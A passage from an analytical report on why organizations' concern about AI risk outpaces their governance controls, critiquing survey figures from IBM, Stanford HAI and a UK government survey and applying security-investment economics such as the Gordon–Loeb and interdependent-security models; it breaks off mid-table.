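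The majority is almost certainly right. Baker Donelson, Security Management and ComplexDiscovery all compare the 68% with 63% a year earlier, and IBM's 2025 report labels that 63% "From all organizations". Baker Donelson seems to have conflated the 68% with a separate finding, that 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) applies the 92% to the smaller group, the one in five organizations that reported an attack on their AI models or applications.

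Mistakes like this are common enough to justify checking the original source. Security Management attributes the 68% to the right group but gives $6 million as the average cost of a data breach. IBM (2026) reports that figure only for malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI.

### What counts as a policy

Organizations with a policy "in development" can reverse the trend in IBM's figures, depending on where a reader puts them:

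| AI governance policy | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 35% |
| Still in development | 22% | 33% |
| In place | 37% | 32% |

The share of organizations without a finished policy rose from 63% to 68%, while the share without even an unfinished one fell six points, so whether things got worse depends on how unfinished policies are counted. Ponemon recruits different organizations each year, so neither change shows what any particular firm did.

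"In development" is also a vague category. It could mean a final text awaiting the board's signature or an item that has been on a committee's agenda for months. Respondents who feel they ought to have a policy will probably find something to count as one in development.

IBM's phrasing is also ambiguous. The 63% in the 2025 report are organizations without governance policies "to manage AI or detect shadow AI", which are two quite different purposes. That probably explains why trade publications described the 2026 figure in two different ways.

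Stanford HAI's 11% has its own wording problem, because the question was about the effects of policies. Respondents could tick several answers and ticked more than two on average. Someone going down a list of benefits and drawbacks is not focused on whether a written policy exists. A direct yes-or-no question might have produced a higher or lower figure.

### One person answering for a company

Surveys treat one employee's answers as the whole company's, but with AI it is not obvious which employee to ask. Stanford HAI found that information security had primary responsibility for AI governance in 21% of organizations, risk and compliance in 19%, a dedicated AI governance role in 17%, and data and analytics in 13%. Most of the rest gave the job to engineering, legal, or internal audit and ethics. A survey that always asks for the head of IT security will therefore often reach someone who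 did not write the AI policy and may not have read it.

IBM's study avoids part of this problem because Ponemon conducted 3,470 interviews at the 600 organizations in the 2025 report, or nearly six at each. But Ponemon chose people who knew about the data breach and what it cost, such as finance chiefs and heads of operations, and they may be unreliable sources on the rules for using chatbots.

Survey respondents can report only the incidents their company has noticed, which can make careful firms look worse than careless ones. A firm that never searches its network logs can honestly report no incidents, even if it had as many as a firm that searched and found three. According to ComplexDiscovery, 43% of the organizations in IBM's 2026 study had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. Employees may well have been using more unapproved AI, but more companies may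 also have been looking for it.

### Flattering answers and interested sponsors

People tend to give answers that make them look good, and most managers know that "yes, we have a policy" is the better answer. DSIT and the Home Office list this bias as a limitation of the UK survey but say they have no direct evidence of it. Interviewers tell businesses that their answers are confidential and anonymous, which presumably reduces the bias.

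Surveys can greatly overstate the share of firms that have a control even if few people lie. Suppose 30% of firms have the control and one in five of the rest say they do, out of optimism or because a similar-sounding rule exists somewhere. The survey result will be 44% (30% plus a fifth of 70%). Unlike random errors, these errors all raise the estimate, so a larger sample makes it more precise but leaves it too high.

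Flattering answers affect the gap less predictably. Saying that the company takes AI risk very seriously is also the respectable answer, and it is even easier than claiming to have a control. If respondents exaggerate both their concern and their controls, the measured gap could be too wide or too narrow. Someone at a company that has just had a breach might even prefer to blame missing rules than their own department's work.

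Many of the organizations that publish these figures earn money from the problem. IBM sells security and governance software, and its 2025 report recommends investing in "integrated security and governance software". McKinsey, EY and PwC sell advice, and Gallagher sells insurance.

A sponsor's commercial interest is more likely to influence which questions a survey asks and which result goes in the headline than to lead anyone to invent numbers. For example, a headline might use the 68% without a finished policy rather than the 35% without any. A high figure can also help a sponsor sell its services. EY's 98% came with the finding that people get around the rules, which gives companies a reason to hire a consultant.

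### Why two totals do not measure a gap

Published surveys usually report how many firms fear AI risk separately from how many have a governance policy. Even if both totals are accurate, readers cannot calculate from them how many firms fear AI risk but have no policy, because that depends on how much the two groups overlap.

If 72 of 100 firms are concerned about a risk and 30 have a control for it, the number that are concerned but lack the control could be anywhere from 42 to 70. It is 42 if all 30 controls belong to concerned firms. It is 70 if all 28 unconcerned firms have the control, because only two of the concerned firms then have it. In general, if a share c of firms are concerned and a share k have the control, the share that are concerned and lack it is at least c − k (or zero, if k is larger) and at most the smaller of c and 1 − k.

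The next table applies this to the UK survey's figures on cyber security and to Stanford HAI's figures on AI risks. For each risk, Stanford HAI charts the share of organizations that consider it relevant beside the share that actively mitigate it.

| Risk | Concerned | Acting | Concerned but not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security as a high priority, and a risk assessment (UK businesses) | 72% | 30% | 42% to 70% |
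| Inaccurate AI output | 74% | 71% | 3% to 29% |
| Cybersecurity risks from AI | 72% | 61% | 11% to 39% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions by AI | 44% | 29% | 15% to 44% |

In the chart, 74% of organizations are worried about inaccuracy and 71% are doing something about it, so as many as 29% could be worried and doing nothing. Because the two figures are so close, a reader would probably guess that almost every worried organization is acting. For autonomous or unintended actions, it is even possible that none of the worried organizations are acting.

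That last case is far-fetched, because worry presumably makes a firm more likely to act. If it does, the true figure lies between the minimum and the figure we would get if the two answers were unrelated, c × (1 − k). For the UK businesses, that narrows the range to between 42% and about 50%. But this assumption has exceptions. In Stanford HAI's results for 2024, 6% of organizations considered physical safety a relevant AI risk and 9% were mitigating it, so at least 3% were acting on a risk they did not call relevant. A hospital might do this because a regulator or a customer insists on it.

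### What a better study would need

The cheapest improvement is to cross-tabulate the answers, counting how many firms gave each combination. DSIT and the Home Office could do this for cyber security without another interview, because the random half of businesses that rated its priority also answered the question about risk assessments. McKinsey and Stanford HAI could do the same for every AI risk on their list. This would give a single number instead of a range of up to 29 points.

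A random sample costs more and needs careful design. To measure wealth, the US Survey of Consumer Finances combined a random sample of 3,824 households with 438 more from two very wealthy groups, because a plain random sample would have included too few rich people. A study of AI policies could similarly take a random sample of all businesses and add extra banks, hospitals and other heavy users of AI. It could then report both the share of firms with a policy and the share of AI use that a policy covers. The UK survey already interviews extra medium and large businesses and corrects for this by weighting, which makes its 2,112 interviews about as informative as a simple random sample of 1,376.

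Checking the answers is the most expensive requirement, but auditors wouldn't have to visit every firm. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen firms say that a person approves AI-drafted letters before they go out. If auditors visit a random 60 of those 600 and find that 45 have a working approval step, the estimated share of all firms with that step falls from 60% to 45%. They should also visit some of the firms that said no, because a respondent may not know about a control in another department.

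There is little evidence of how far companies' survey answers differ from what an auditor would find, and even less for AI controls. The UK survey by DSIT and the Home Office gives a rough hint. It found that 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five technical areas covered by Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, but only 5% held the certificate. Most of that difference need not be exaggeration, since only 17% of businesses recognized the name Cyber Essentials when interviewers mentioned it, and a firm can have good controls without applying for a certificate. The comparison shows that outsiders have checked few of these claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

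Researchers have made better comparisons between self-reports and behavior outside business. In the weight-loss study, people who under-reported their food also over-reported their exercise, by an average of 51%. Researchers don't yet know whether compliance officers describe approval processes more accurately than dieters report what they eat. Finding out would be hard because companies would have to let auditors in, and those with the weakest controls have the most reason to refuse.

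## Why more control may not pay the firm

A firm that worries about AI risk but has no controls for it might be making the right decision for itself. A control pays only if it lowers the firm's expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) by more than the control costs. Economists have a standard method for making this comparison in computer security, and most of it applies to AI.

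### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Their model has four main ingredients:

- v, the probability of a loss if the firm spends nothing extra
- L, the size of the loss
- z, the extra spending on protection
- S(z, v), the probability of a loss that remains after the firm spends z

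(Gordon and Loeb also include the chance that nobody attacks. Treating an attack as certain keeps L equal to the full loss.)

If the firm spends nothing extra, its expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers this to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit of the spending is:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The firm should choose the z that makes this as large as possible. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of spending removes the risk completely. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar lowers its expected loss by one dollar. Beyond that point, more spending still makes the firm safer, but it costs more than it saves.

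Calculating a figure requires a formula for S, and one of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb consider is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If the invented bank has a 20% chance of losing $5 million (v = 0.2) and α is 0.00001, its expected loss is $1 million, and the first $100,000 of spending halves the risk.

| Extra spending | Remaining probability | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
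|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $216,000 | 6.3% | $316,000 | $532,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $250,000 | $550,000 |
| $500,000 | 3.3% | $167,000 | $667,000 |

The best amount to spend is z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α, which here is about $216,000. That leaves the bank with an expected loss of about $316,000, equivalent to roughly a one-in-16 chance of losing $5 million. Its chief risk officer could truthfully answer "very concerned" in a survey and still be right to oppose a bigger budget.

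For some firms, the best amount of extra spending is zero. The first dollar lowers the expected loss by αvL dollars, which is $10 for the bank. It saves exactly one dollar if a firm's expected loss is $100,000, and less than a dollar if the expected loss is smaller. A firm with a 4% chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $80,000, so spending nothing extra is in its interest even if it fears the loss.

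The $100,000 threshold depends on α, whose value is made up here. If $10,000 were enough to halve the risk, the threshold would fall to $10,000. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to skip an expensive approval system than to skip a one-page rule on what staff may paste into a chatbot.

Under Gordon and Loeb's second formula, S = v^(αz+1), a firm may be right to leave its most exposed information unprotected. With the same α and a possible loss of $400,000, it should spend money only if the vulnerability v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already fairly safe, and above it protection costs too much. Their example is a company trying to sell a business unit. So many people could leak the news that monitoring them all is too expensive. An employer trying to stop staff from using chatbots on their own phones may be in a similar position.

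### Where the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. It is often much less. With the formula used for the bank, it is at most 25%, and the bank's $216,000 is about 22% of its expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every formula that met their assumptions. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by Willemson, showed that it does not by constructing cases in which the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss. Willemson then relaxed a technical condition on how smooth S must be and constructed cases close to 100%. A firm facing a $1 million expected loss, for instance, should buy a $900,000 system if it would eliminate nearly all of that loss and anything cheaper would do much less.

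The limit also fails to hold when there are fixed costs, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. The bank gains about $468,000 from its best choice. Suppose it first has to spend $300,000 on listing its AI systems and setting up logs, which reduces no risk by itself. It should still go ahead, and its total spending of $516,000 would be more than half of the expected loss. If the fixed cost were above $468,000, it should spend nothing. Much of AI governance seems to involve fixed costs. For example, writing a policy for 20 people takes nearly as long as writing one for 200. This may partly explain why large UK businesses are so much more likely than micro businesses to have a formal cyber security policy.

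The best amount for a firm to spend on security can rise when attackers respond to its defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model and finds that a firm may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) also finds that optimal spending rises when an attacker invests in getting past the defences. These findings are relevant to AI systems that criminals try to manipulate, but they have little bearing on a chatbot that makes up a figure in a credit letter, since no attacker is involved.

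*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the 37% limit as a general rule for controls on AI agents and describes a firm that spends more as over-insuring, which is too strong given the exceptions. Its practical advice is better. An organization that cannot reconstruct what its agents did cannot estimate the harm they might cause, so it cannot tell whether its controls are worth the money.

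### What breaches cost the firms that have them

Most cyber incidents cost UK businesses very little. DSIT and the Home Office asked businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the past year how much the most disruptive one had cost. The median answer was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. For medium and large businesses, the median was £30 and the 95th percentile was £10,000. The figures are low partly because the survey counts failed attempts, and for 69% of the businesses the most disruptive incident was phishing. Most (72%) said getting back to normal took "no time at all".

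Costs were higher when an attack had a concrete outcome, such as lost money or files, but the median was still only £560. Among medium and large businesses with such an outcome, one in ten put the cost at £83,600 or more, although that figure comes from just 47 businesses.

IBM reports a mean cost of $4.99 million per breach for its 2026 sample. This is consistent with the UK figures because IBM studied much more serious incidents and used a mean rather than a median. DSIT and the Home Office stopped publishing the mean this year because the costs were too skewed for it to be reliable. Budgeting for IBM's mean would probably lead a small business to spend far too much, while a bank would spend nothing if it relied on the UK median.

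A study by Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the think tank RAND, supports the view that many firms have little to gain from more security. Romanosky used a private dataset of about 12,000 incidents at American companies. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly as much as a typical company's yearly information security budget. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue, while businesses may lose around 5% to fraud. Romanosky concluded that firms "lack a strong incentive" to invest more and suggested that they might already be doing the right thing. This is true at most from the firm's point of view, because these costs leave out most of what customers lose.

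The mean cost of a breach in Romanosky's data is far higher than the typical cost. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists a median of $170,000, a mean of $5.87 million and a maximum of $572 million for 602 data breaches. The largest breach accounts for about 16% of the total cost. CISA therefore considers the mean a poor summary of cyber losses.

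The Gordon–Loeb calculation requires the mean loss. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of a breach. If it uses the median of $170,000, its expected loss is $8,500 and, with the bank's α, it should spend nothing. If it uses the mean, its expected loss is about $294,000 and it should spend about $71,000. Neither figure is right for every firm, because a company with $10 million in revenue will not have a $572 million breach.

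Share prices offer another way to measure the cost to a firm, because they should reflect lost customers and future lawsuits as well as immediate bills. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examines news of cyber incidents at 119 listed North American firms between 2012 and 2022. Over the three days around the news, the firms' shares lost an average of 0.89% relative to what market movements would predict.

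Most earlier studies found statistically significant falls in share prices after an incident. Celeny and colleagues got the same result at first, but it disappeared once they allowed for share prices being more volatile around an incident and for the prices of similar firms tending to move together. Some kinds of incident still stood out, with data breaches associated with an average fall of 1.3% and incidents at healthcare firms with one of 5.21%.

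Breaches may still hurt shareholders even though the average fall of 0.89% was not statistically significant, since a fall of that size is a lot of money at a large company. Three days may also be too short to measure the full loss. Celeny and colleagues cite research by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that breached firms' shares underperformed by 3.5% over a year and that breached banks lost deposits. Still, most executives have little reason, on this evidence, to expect a breach to ruin their company.

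### Rare, very large losses

A rare disaster can make up most of a firm's expected loss even though hardly any firms experience one. One large travel company told the UK survey's interviewers about a phone scam in which criminals had researched an employee for 12 months and "nearly got away with half a million pounds". A 1% chance of losing £500,000 adds £5,000 to a firm's expected loss, and 95% of the surveyed businesses lost less than that in their worst incident.

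Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model. They assumed a firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome and is indifferent between losing $50,000 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $5 million. This assumption is unrealistic if the larger loss would destroy the firm. A firm that wants to avoid ruin should spend more than the model implies.

But a firm's owners can generally lose no more than the firm is worth, which pushes spending down. Suppose a company worth $20 million has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss. The full expected loss is $5 million, which would justify spending about $607,000 with the bank's α. But the owners can lose only $20 million, so their expected loss is $200,000 and they should spend about $41,000. The worst outcomes, which people who fear advanced AI tend to have in mind, may therefore have little influence on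 a company's budget.

### Delay and lost use

Besides its price, a control can cost a firm money by slowing down or preventing useful work. If the bank's AI assistant saves $80,000 a month, a three-month approval process before launch costs $240,000 in lost savings, which is more than the entire $216,000 the bank should spend in the example above.

Human review can be expensive too. Suppose the bank sends 50,000 AI-drafted letters a year and an officer spends five minutes reviewing each, at $60 an hour. The review costs $250,000. If one letter in 1,000 contains a serious error that would cost the bank $2,000, and officers catch 80% of those errors, the review saves only $80,000. If half of the errors are in the 5,000 letters that refuse credit, reviewing only those letters costs $25,000 and saves $40,000. Only the narrower policy pays for itself, even though reviewing every letter looks more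 responsible.

Losing valuable uses of AI also gives firms a reason to want better governance. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it. The most valuable uses often require the AI to have broad access to data and the authority to act. If the firm cannot limit that access, a more capable system gets more of it, so a breach does more damage.

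Like the Gordon–Loeb model, Choi's implies that a firm should spend nothing on defence if the potential damage is small enough. Above that threshold, Choi's profit equation implies that the best level of AI use is

θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

where θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the firm's work processes are for AI, and λ is how damaging a breach would be. Take μ = 5 and λ = 4, in arbitrary units. As capability rises from 1 to 4, the best level of use falls from 3 to 2, because the added risk outweighs the added productivity. If better access limits cut λ from 4 to 1, the best level at a capability of 4 rises from 2 to 6.

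Whether real firms behave this way is uncertain. Choi notes that surveys are consistent with the link between capability and broad access but do not establish it. The UK survey shows some sign of the caution the model predicts. One small utility or production business described its approach to AI as "a slow burn process" and was running only a heavily restricted website chatbot. A business like that has few formal AI controls to report because it has kept its use of AI small.

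### The value of waiting

The Gordon–Loeb model covers a single period, so it cannot represent a firm's decision to wait. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) criticizes the model for leaving out timing and the arrival of new technology. This omission is serious for AI, because a firm that builds controls around one system may replace that system within a year.

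A firm can gain more by waiting to buy a control, even when buying it now would be profitable. For example, a control might cost $240,000 and reduce the firm's expected loss by $100,000 a year for four years, but there is a 50% chance that the firm will change its AI system after the first year and make the control useless. If the firm buys now, it can expect to save $250,000 ($100,000 in the first year plus half of $300,000), for a net gain of $10,000. If it waits a year and buys only if the system has stayed the same, it has a 50% chance of gaining $60,000, for an expected gain of $30,000.

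If the risk were larger, so that the control saved $150,000 a year, buying now would be worth $135,000 and waiting only $105,000. Waiting makes sense when a control is expensive and hard to reuse and the risk in the meantime is modest. It is hard to justify for a short written rule, which costs little and which the firm can rewrite when the technology changes.

DSIT and the Home Office report that some organizations hesitant about AI wanted stronger and more up-to-date regulation before trying it. One large travel business said the government needed to "establish a standard [AI] framework". These firms were delaying their use of AI, which also delays most of the risk, whereas a firm that already uses AI but delays controlling it is exposed to that risk while it waits.

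*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarizes work by Gordon and colleagues, who found that when firms share security information, they become less uncertain and have less reason to delay investment. If the same is true of AI, firms that could learn from each other's failures would adopt controls sooner, even if those failures cost just as much.

### Misjudged risks and outdated losses

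All these calculations assume that a firm knows roughly how much risk it faces, and many firms probably do not. DSIT and the Home Office found that tracking the cost of cyber incidents was not a priority for most of the organizations they interviewed. Those that did measure it usually counted only staff time or insurance.

Firms also learn little about rare events from experience. A firm with a 1% yearly chance of a disaster has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 99% for a firm with a 0.1% yearly chance. Ten years without a disaster are therefore very weak evidence of which risk a firm faces, although the firm with the higher risk should expect ten times the losses.

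Firms seem to react to recent events rather than to a steady estimate of risk. In the UK survey, 83% of businesses whose worst incident had a concrete outcome took action to prevent another, compared with 61% of all businesses that described an incident. Some organizations used news of attacks elsewhere to win bigger security budgets. In a follow-up study by IBM and Ponemon in May 2026, 85% of organizations said they planned to spend more on security after learning about the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI models. Only 64% had planned to do so after their own breach. These are plans rather than budgets, and news about a new technology is a good reason to revise an estimate of risk. The responses don't show whether firms had been spending too little or were about to spend too much.

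Even a firm with perfect records could misjudge future losses by assuming they will resemble past ones. *IRIS 2022*, a study of cyber incidents by the research firm Cyentia Institute, reported that financial losses had not increased in 20 years. But *IRIS 2025* found that the median loss had risen 15-fold since 2008, from $190,000 to almost $3 million. It also estimated that a typical firm's yearly chance of an incident had risen from 2.5% to 9.3%.

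The two editions are hard to reconcile, and some of the increase may come from changes in method or in which incidents become public. But if the later figures are even roughly right, a typical firm should now spend more than before. Multiplying the chance of an incident by the median loss gives about $4,750 for 2008 and $279,000 for 2024. With the bank's α, the firm should have spent nothing extra in 2008 and about $67,000 in 2024. A firm that never revisited its original budget would now be spending too little by its own standards.

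Firms have much less data on losses from their own use of AI, and most of it comes from systems they have since replaced. If a firm has used AI only to draft letters and is about to let it approve payments, it can tell little from its past inexpensive mistakes about whether controls on payments would save more than they cost.

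## Harm that falls on outsiders or depends on other firms

The hypothetical bank did best by spending $216,000 on protection when it counted only its own possible loss of $5 million. Suppose the failure is a leak of loan files that would also cost customers $15 million in fraud and wasted time. The combined loss is then $20 million, and the same investment formula puts the best spending for the bank and its customers together at about $532,000, of which the bank's $216,000 is about 41%.

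| Bank's extra spending | Chance of a leak | Bank's spending plus expected loss | Customers' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| $216,000 | 6.3% | $532,000 | $949,000 | $1,481,000 |
| $532,000 | 3.2% | $691,000 | $474,000 | $1,165,000 |

Spending $532,000 instead of $216,000 would leave the bank about $158,000 worse off on average and its customers $474,000 better off. The bank has no financial reason to spend the extra money unless it has to compensate its customers.

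Although the bank bears only a quarter of the loss, the protection it buys for its own sake still cuts customers' expected loss by more than two-thirds. The first dollars spent on protection reduce the risk most, and the bank's own share of the loss is enough to justify spending them.

Outsiders do worse when the firm has little to lose. A firm with a 4% chance of losing $2 million does best for itself by spending nothing extra. If the same failure would also cost outsiders $6 million, the best amount for the firm and outsiders together is about $79,000.

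Outsiders do worse when a control protects only them. For example, testing a hiring tool for bias against older applicants does not prevent a data leak, which could also hurt the employer. If the bias costs the employer nothing, the employer does best financially by spending nothing on the test, however much the applicants lose.

### People who did not choose the AI

An employer that screens job applications with AI may never notice that it rejected a good candidate, because it hires someone else who is nearly as good. The rejected applicant misses out on the job and usually can't tell why. In Stanford HAI's example of proper oversight, a person reviews every rejection, and the employer tells candidates about the AI, explains the main factors in the decision and lets them ask for reconsideration. The employer would pay for all of this, but applicants would get most of the benefit.

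Data leaks spread the harm over many more people. Shim (2010), in *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*, mentions a 2008 attack in which hackers obtained private information on about 10 million customers of Internet Auction, eBay's Korean affiliate. If each customer had spent an hour changing passwords and checking bank statements, they would have lost 10 million hours in total, none of which would have appeared in the company's accounts. A chatbot with access to customer records could cause a leak of the same size.

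Impersonation can hurt people who have no dealings with the companies involved. In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about scammers who used AI-generated videos of him to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. Stanford HAI reports that one woman nearly divorced her husband. After the American retailer Joann Fabrics filed for bankruptcy that year, scammers copied its website and took shoppers' payments for goods that never arrived. In both cases the user of the AI was a criminal, so an AI policy at the user's end would not have helped. The companies that built the tools or hosted the fake accounts and websites could have made the fraud harder, but they lost little from it.

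Customers harmed by a supplier's AI are in a better position than rejected applicants or impersonated actors because they have a contract with the firm responsible. If a payroll company adds an AI assistant that miscalculates wages, hundreds of client firms may suffer, but they can demand compensation. They can also pay more for a product with better controls, if they can tell which product that is.

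### Total effort, the weakest member and the best member

Protection often depends on several firms at once, and the result varies with how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three cases with a city wall. The city's safety may depend on the total work everyone puts into the wall, on the height of its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

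Suppose a failure of a shared system would cost firm A $5 million and firm B $2 million. As with the bank, the chance of failure is 20%, and the first $100,000 of effective spending halves it. If each firm acted alone, A would spend $216,000 and B would spend $100,000.

| Safety depends on | What A and B choose separately | What would be best for both |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A spends $216,000, B nothing | $274,000 in total |
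| The weakest member | At most $100,000 each | $165,000 each |
| The best member | A spends $216,000 and B nothing, or B spends $100,000 and A nothing | One firm spends $274,000 |

When safety depends on the firms' total effort, the firm with the most to gain per dollar sets the level of safety and the other contributes nothing. Varian notes that such extreme free riding comes from the model's simple form. When safety depends on the weakest member, the firm with the least to gain sets the level, because A gains nothing by spending more than B. Any equal amount below $100,000 is also stable, including zero, although both firms would prefer the highest stable amount.

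The example shows that the keenest firm doesn't always do all the work, although Varian says it does in both the best-member and total-effort cases, which he treats as equivalent. In the best-member case, if B has already spent $100,000, A's expected loss is $500,000. Building better protection would bring A's combined spending and expected loss to at least $532,000, so A does best to rely on B's weaker protection. In the total-effort case, A can get the same result by committing first to spend nothing. B will then spend $100,000, which leaves A $32,000 better off and the system less safe.

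Adding firms makes a system safer when safety depends on their total effort, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm with a very strong reason to invest. It makes the system less safe when safety depends on the weakest member, because the group is also more likely to include a firm with very little reason to invest.

Reporting AI incidents is fairly close to the total-effort case. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Every report helps all the firms that use similar systems. But a firm can read the database without reporting its own failures, and it avoids some embarrassment by keeping them private.

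Safeguards against impersonation depend more on the weakest member. A scammer who wants to fake an actor's face needs only one tool that allows it, so strict rules at nine developers achieve little if a tenth has none. (Competition between developers for customers makes this worse.)

Written guidance needs only one good contributor, because every firm can use the same free template. NIST has already published a framework, so nobody else has to write one. Each firm still has to build its own controls, which may partly explain why guidance on AI governance is plentiful but working controls are not.

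Many real systems mix the three. Anderson and Moore point out that a program's safety can depend on its most careless programmer, while testing depends on everyone's combined effort. They conclude that software companies should hire fewer, more competent programmers and more testers. By the same reasoning, a firm setting up an AI agent should let a few skilled people decide what the agent can access and ask many people to try to break it.

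### When a control pays only if the other firm has one

A firm may also skip a control because its partners have skipped theirs. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, begin with the example of airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta that reached the plane via Frankfurt. An airline that screens only the bags it checks in itself is still exposed to bombs in bags transferred from other airlines.

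Suppose two firms connect their AI systems. Without controls, each firm has a 10% chance of a failure that costs it $1 million and a 30% chance of passing on a failure that costs its partner $1 million. Controls cost $80,000 and stop all failures that start inside the firm, but not those that arrive from the partner. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

| | Partner invests | Partner does not invest |
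|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | $80,000 | $380,000 |
| Firm does not invest | $100,000 | $370,000 |

If the partner invests, controls are worth up to $100,000 to the firm (10% of $1 million), so paying $80,000 for them makes sense. If the partner doesn't invest, the firm has a 30% chance of suffering the loss anyway. Its own controls then help only in the other 70% of cases, so they are worth $70,000, less than they cost.

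"All invest" and "none invest" are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. The firms can remain stuck at "none invest", with an expected cost of $370,000 each, when both investing would cost them $80,000 each. Each firm may be worried and still be right that buying controls on its own would waste money.

At this price a credible promise is enough, because once one firm invests, the other wants to as well. If the controls cost $150,000, a promise would not be enough, because each firm would be better off not investing, whatever the other did. Yet both would be better off if both invested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it holds for any price between $100,000 and $370,000. To get both to invest, the firms need a binding agreement, a subsidy or a penalty.

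The result depends heavily on the 30% in this example, which is high. If a careless partner had only a 5% chance of passing on a failure, the firm's controls would be worth $95,000, and the firm would buy them. But small risks add up when a firm has many partners. With four careless partners at 5% each, the controls are worth about $81,000. With five, they are worth about $77,000, which is less than they cost.

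Suppose six identical firms are all connected to each other, and each will invest in controls only if at most four of its partners lack them. If no firm has controls, each has five partners without them, so none will invest. If one firm is persuaded or forced to go first, the other five each have only four partners without controls, and all of them will follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, study the smallest group that can tip the rest into investing and show that it is also the cheapest. With six firms, that group is a single firm, but with 20 firms and the same threshold, it would be 15.

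The argument depends on Kunreuther and Heal's stated assumption that two failures do no more damage than one. That is reasonable for a plane crash or a leak of all of a firm's customer records, but wrong for errors in credit letters, where each error adds its own cost. If losses add up, the firm's controls are worth $100,000 whatever its partner does. The partner's carelessness still hurts the firm but no longer gives it a reason to be careless too.

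### Shared models and suppliers

If many firms build on one AI model, a flaw in that model can affect all of them at once. Kunreuther and Heal describe a similar risk with computer viruses, which can damage every machine they reach, whereas a bomb can destroy only one plane. In their virus case, the value of a firm's own controls falls towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

If the developer of a bank's AI assistant is careless about updates, the bank could lose customer data even after training its clerks and filtering what they type. Those controls are then worth less to the bank, so it may see little point in having them.

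Some controls are worth more when a partner is careless, because they also stop failures that arrive from the partner. Kunreuther and Heal mention that one airline, El Al, screened bags transferred from other airlines. If the controls in the two-firm example worked this way, they would be worth $100,000 next to a careful partner and $370,000 next to a careless one. A loan officer who reads every AI-drafted refusal is this kind of control, because the officer can catch errors from either the bank's data or the developer's update. So a firm that distrusts its supplier has more reason to check the system's output, even if it has less reason to improve the input.

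A firm could also refuse to deal with careless suppliers. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could reject bags transferred from airlines that don't screen them, perhaps through their trade association. Large buyers of AI could similarly require controls in their contracts. But most UK businesses don't formally review their suppliers' risks, and a firm with ten employees has little power to set terms with the developer of a leading model.

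### Why firms sometimes protect themselves too much

An attacker who looks for the easiest target can reverse the usual result. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may rob the house next door instead, so the alarm harms the neighbor.

Suppose criminals who clone executives' voices plan to steal $1 million from one of ten firms. Each firm has a 10% chance of being the victim, so its expected loss is $100,000, which is more than the $80,000 price of a verification system. But the first nine firms to install the system spend $720,000 between them and prevent no theft, because the criminals rob the tenth. If the tenth firm also installs it and the criminals give up, the ten firms have spent $800,000 to save $1 million. If the criminals rob an eleventh firm instead, the ten firms have spent $800,000 and the $1 million is still stolen.

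In *Network Security and Contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) find that this shifting of attacks gives firms an added incentive to overinvest, and that some firms may overinvest even without it to make up for careless partners. Using a different model, de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) find that random attacks always lead to underinvestment, but that attacks on the least protected target may not.

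The evidence from real firms is thin. Shim's model also implies that firms invest too much against targeted attacks and too little against viruses and other untargeted attacks. But in Korean survey data from 2007 and 2008, firms that had experienced targeted attacks invested less in security than firms that had experienced untargeted ones. This doesn't quite refute the model, since a firm can spend less than others and still spend more than is best for everyone, but it suggests that overinvestment can't be assumed.

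For AI, overinvestment is most plausible in defences against fraud and phishing by outsiders. A firm could spend too much on those and too little on checking its own hiring tool.

### Whether firms neglect the risks that fall on others

The Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey allows a rough test of the externality theory, which predicts that firms neglect risks that hurt other people. The last column shows the share of organizations mitigating each risk divided by the share that called it relevant.

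| AI risk | Relevant | Mitigated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
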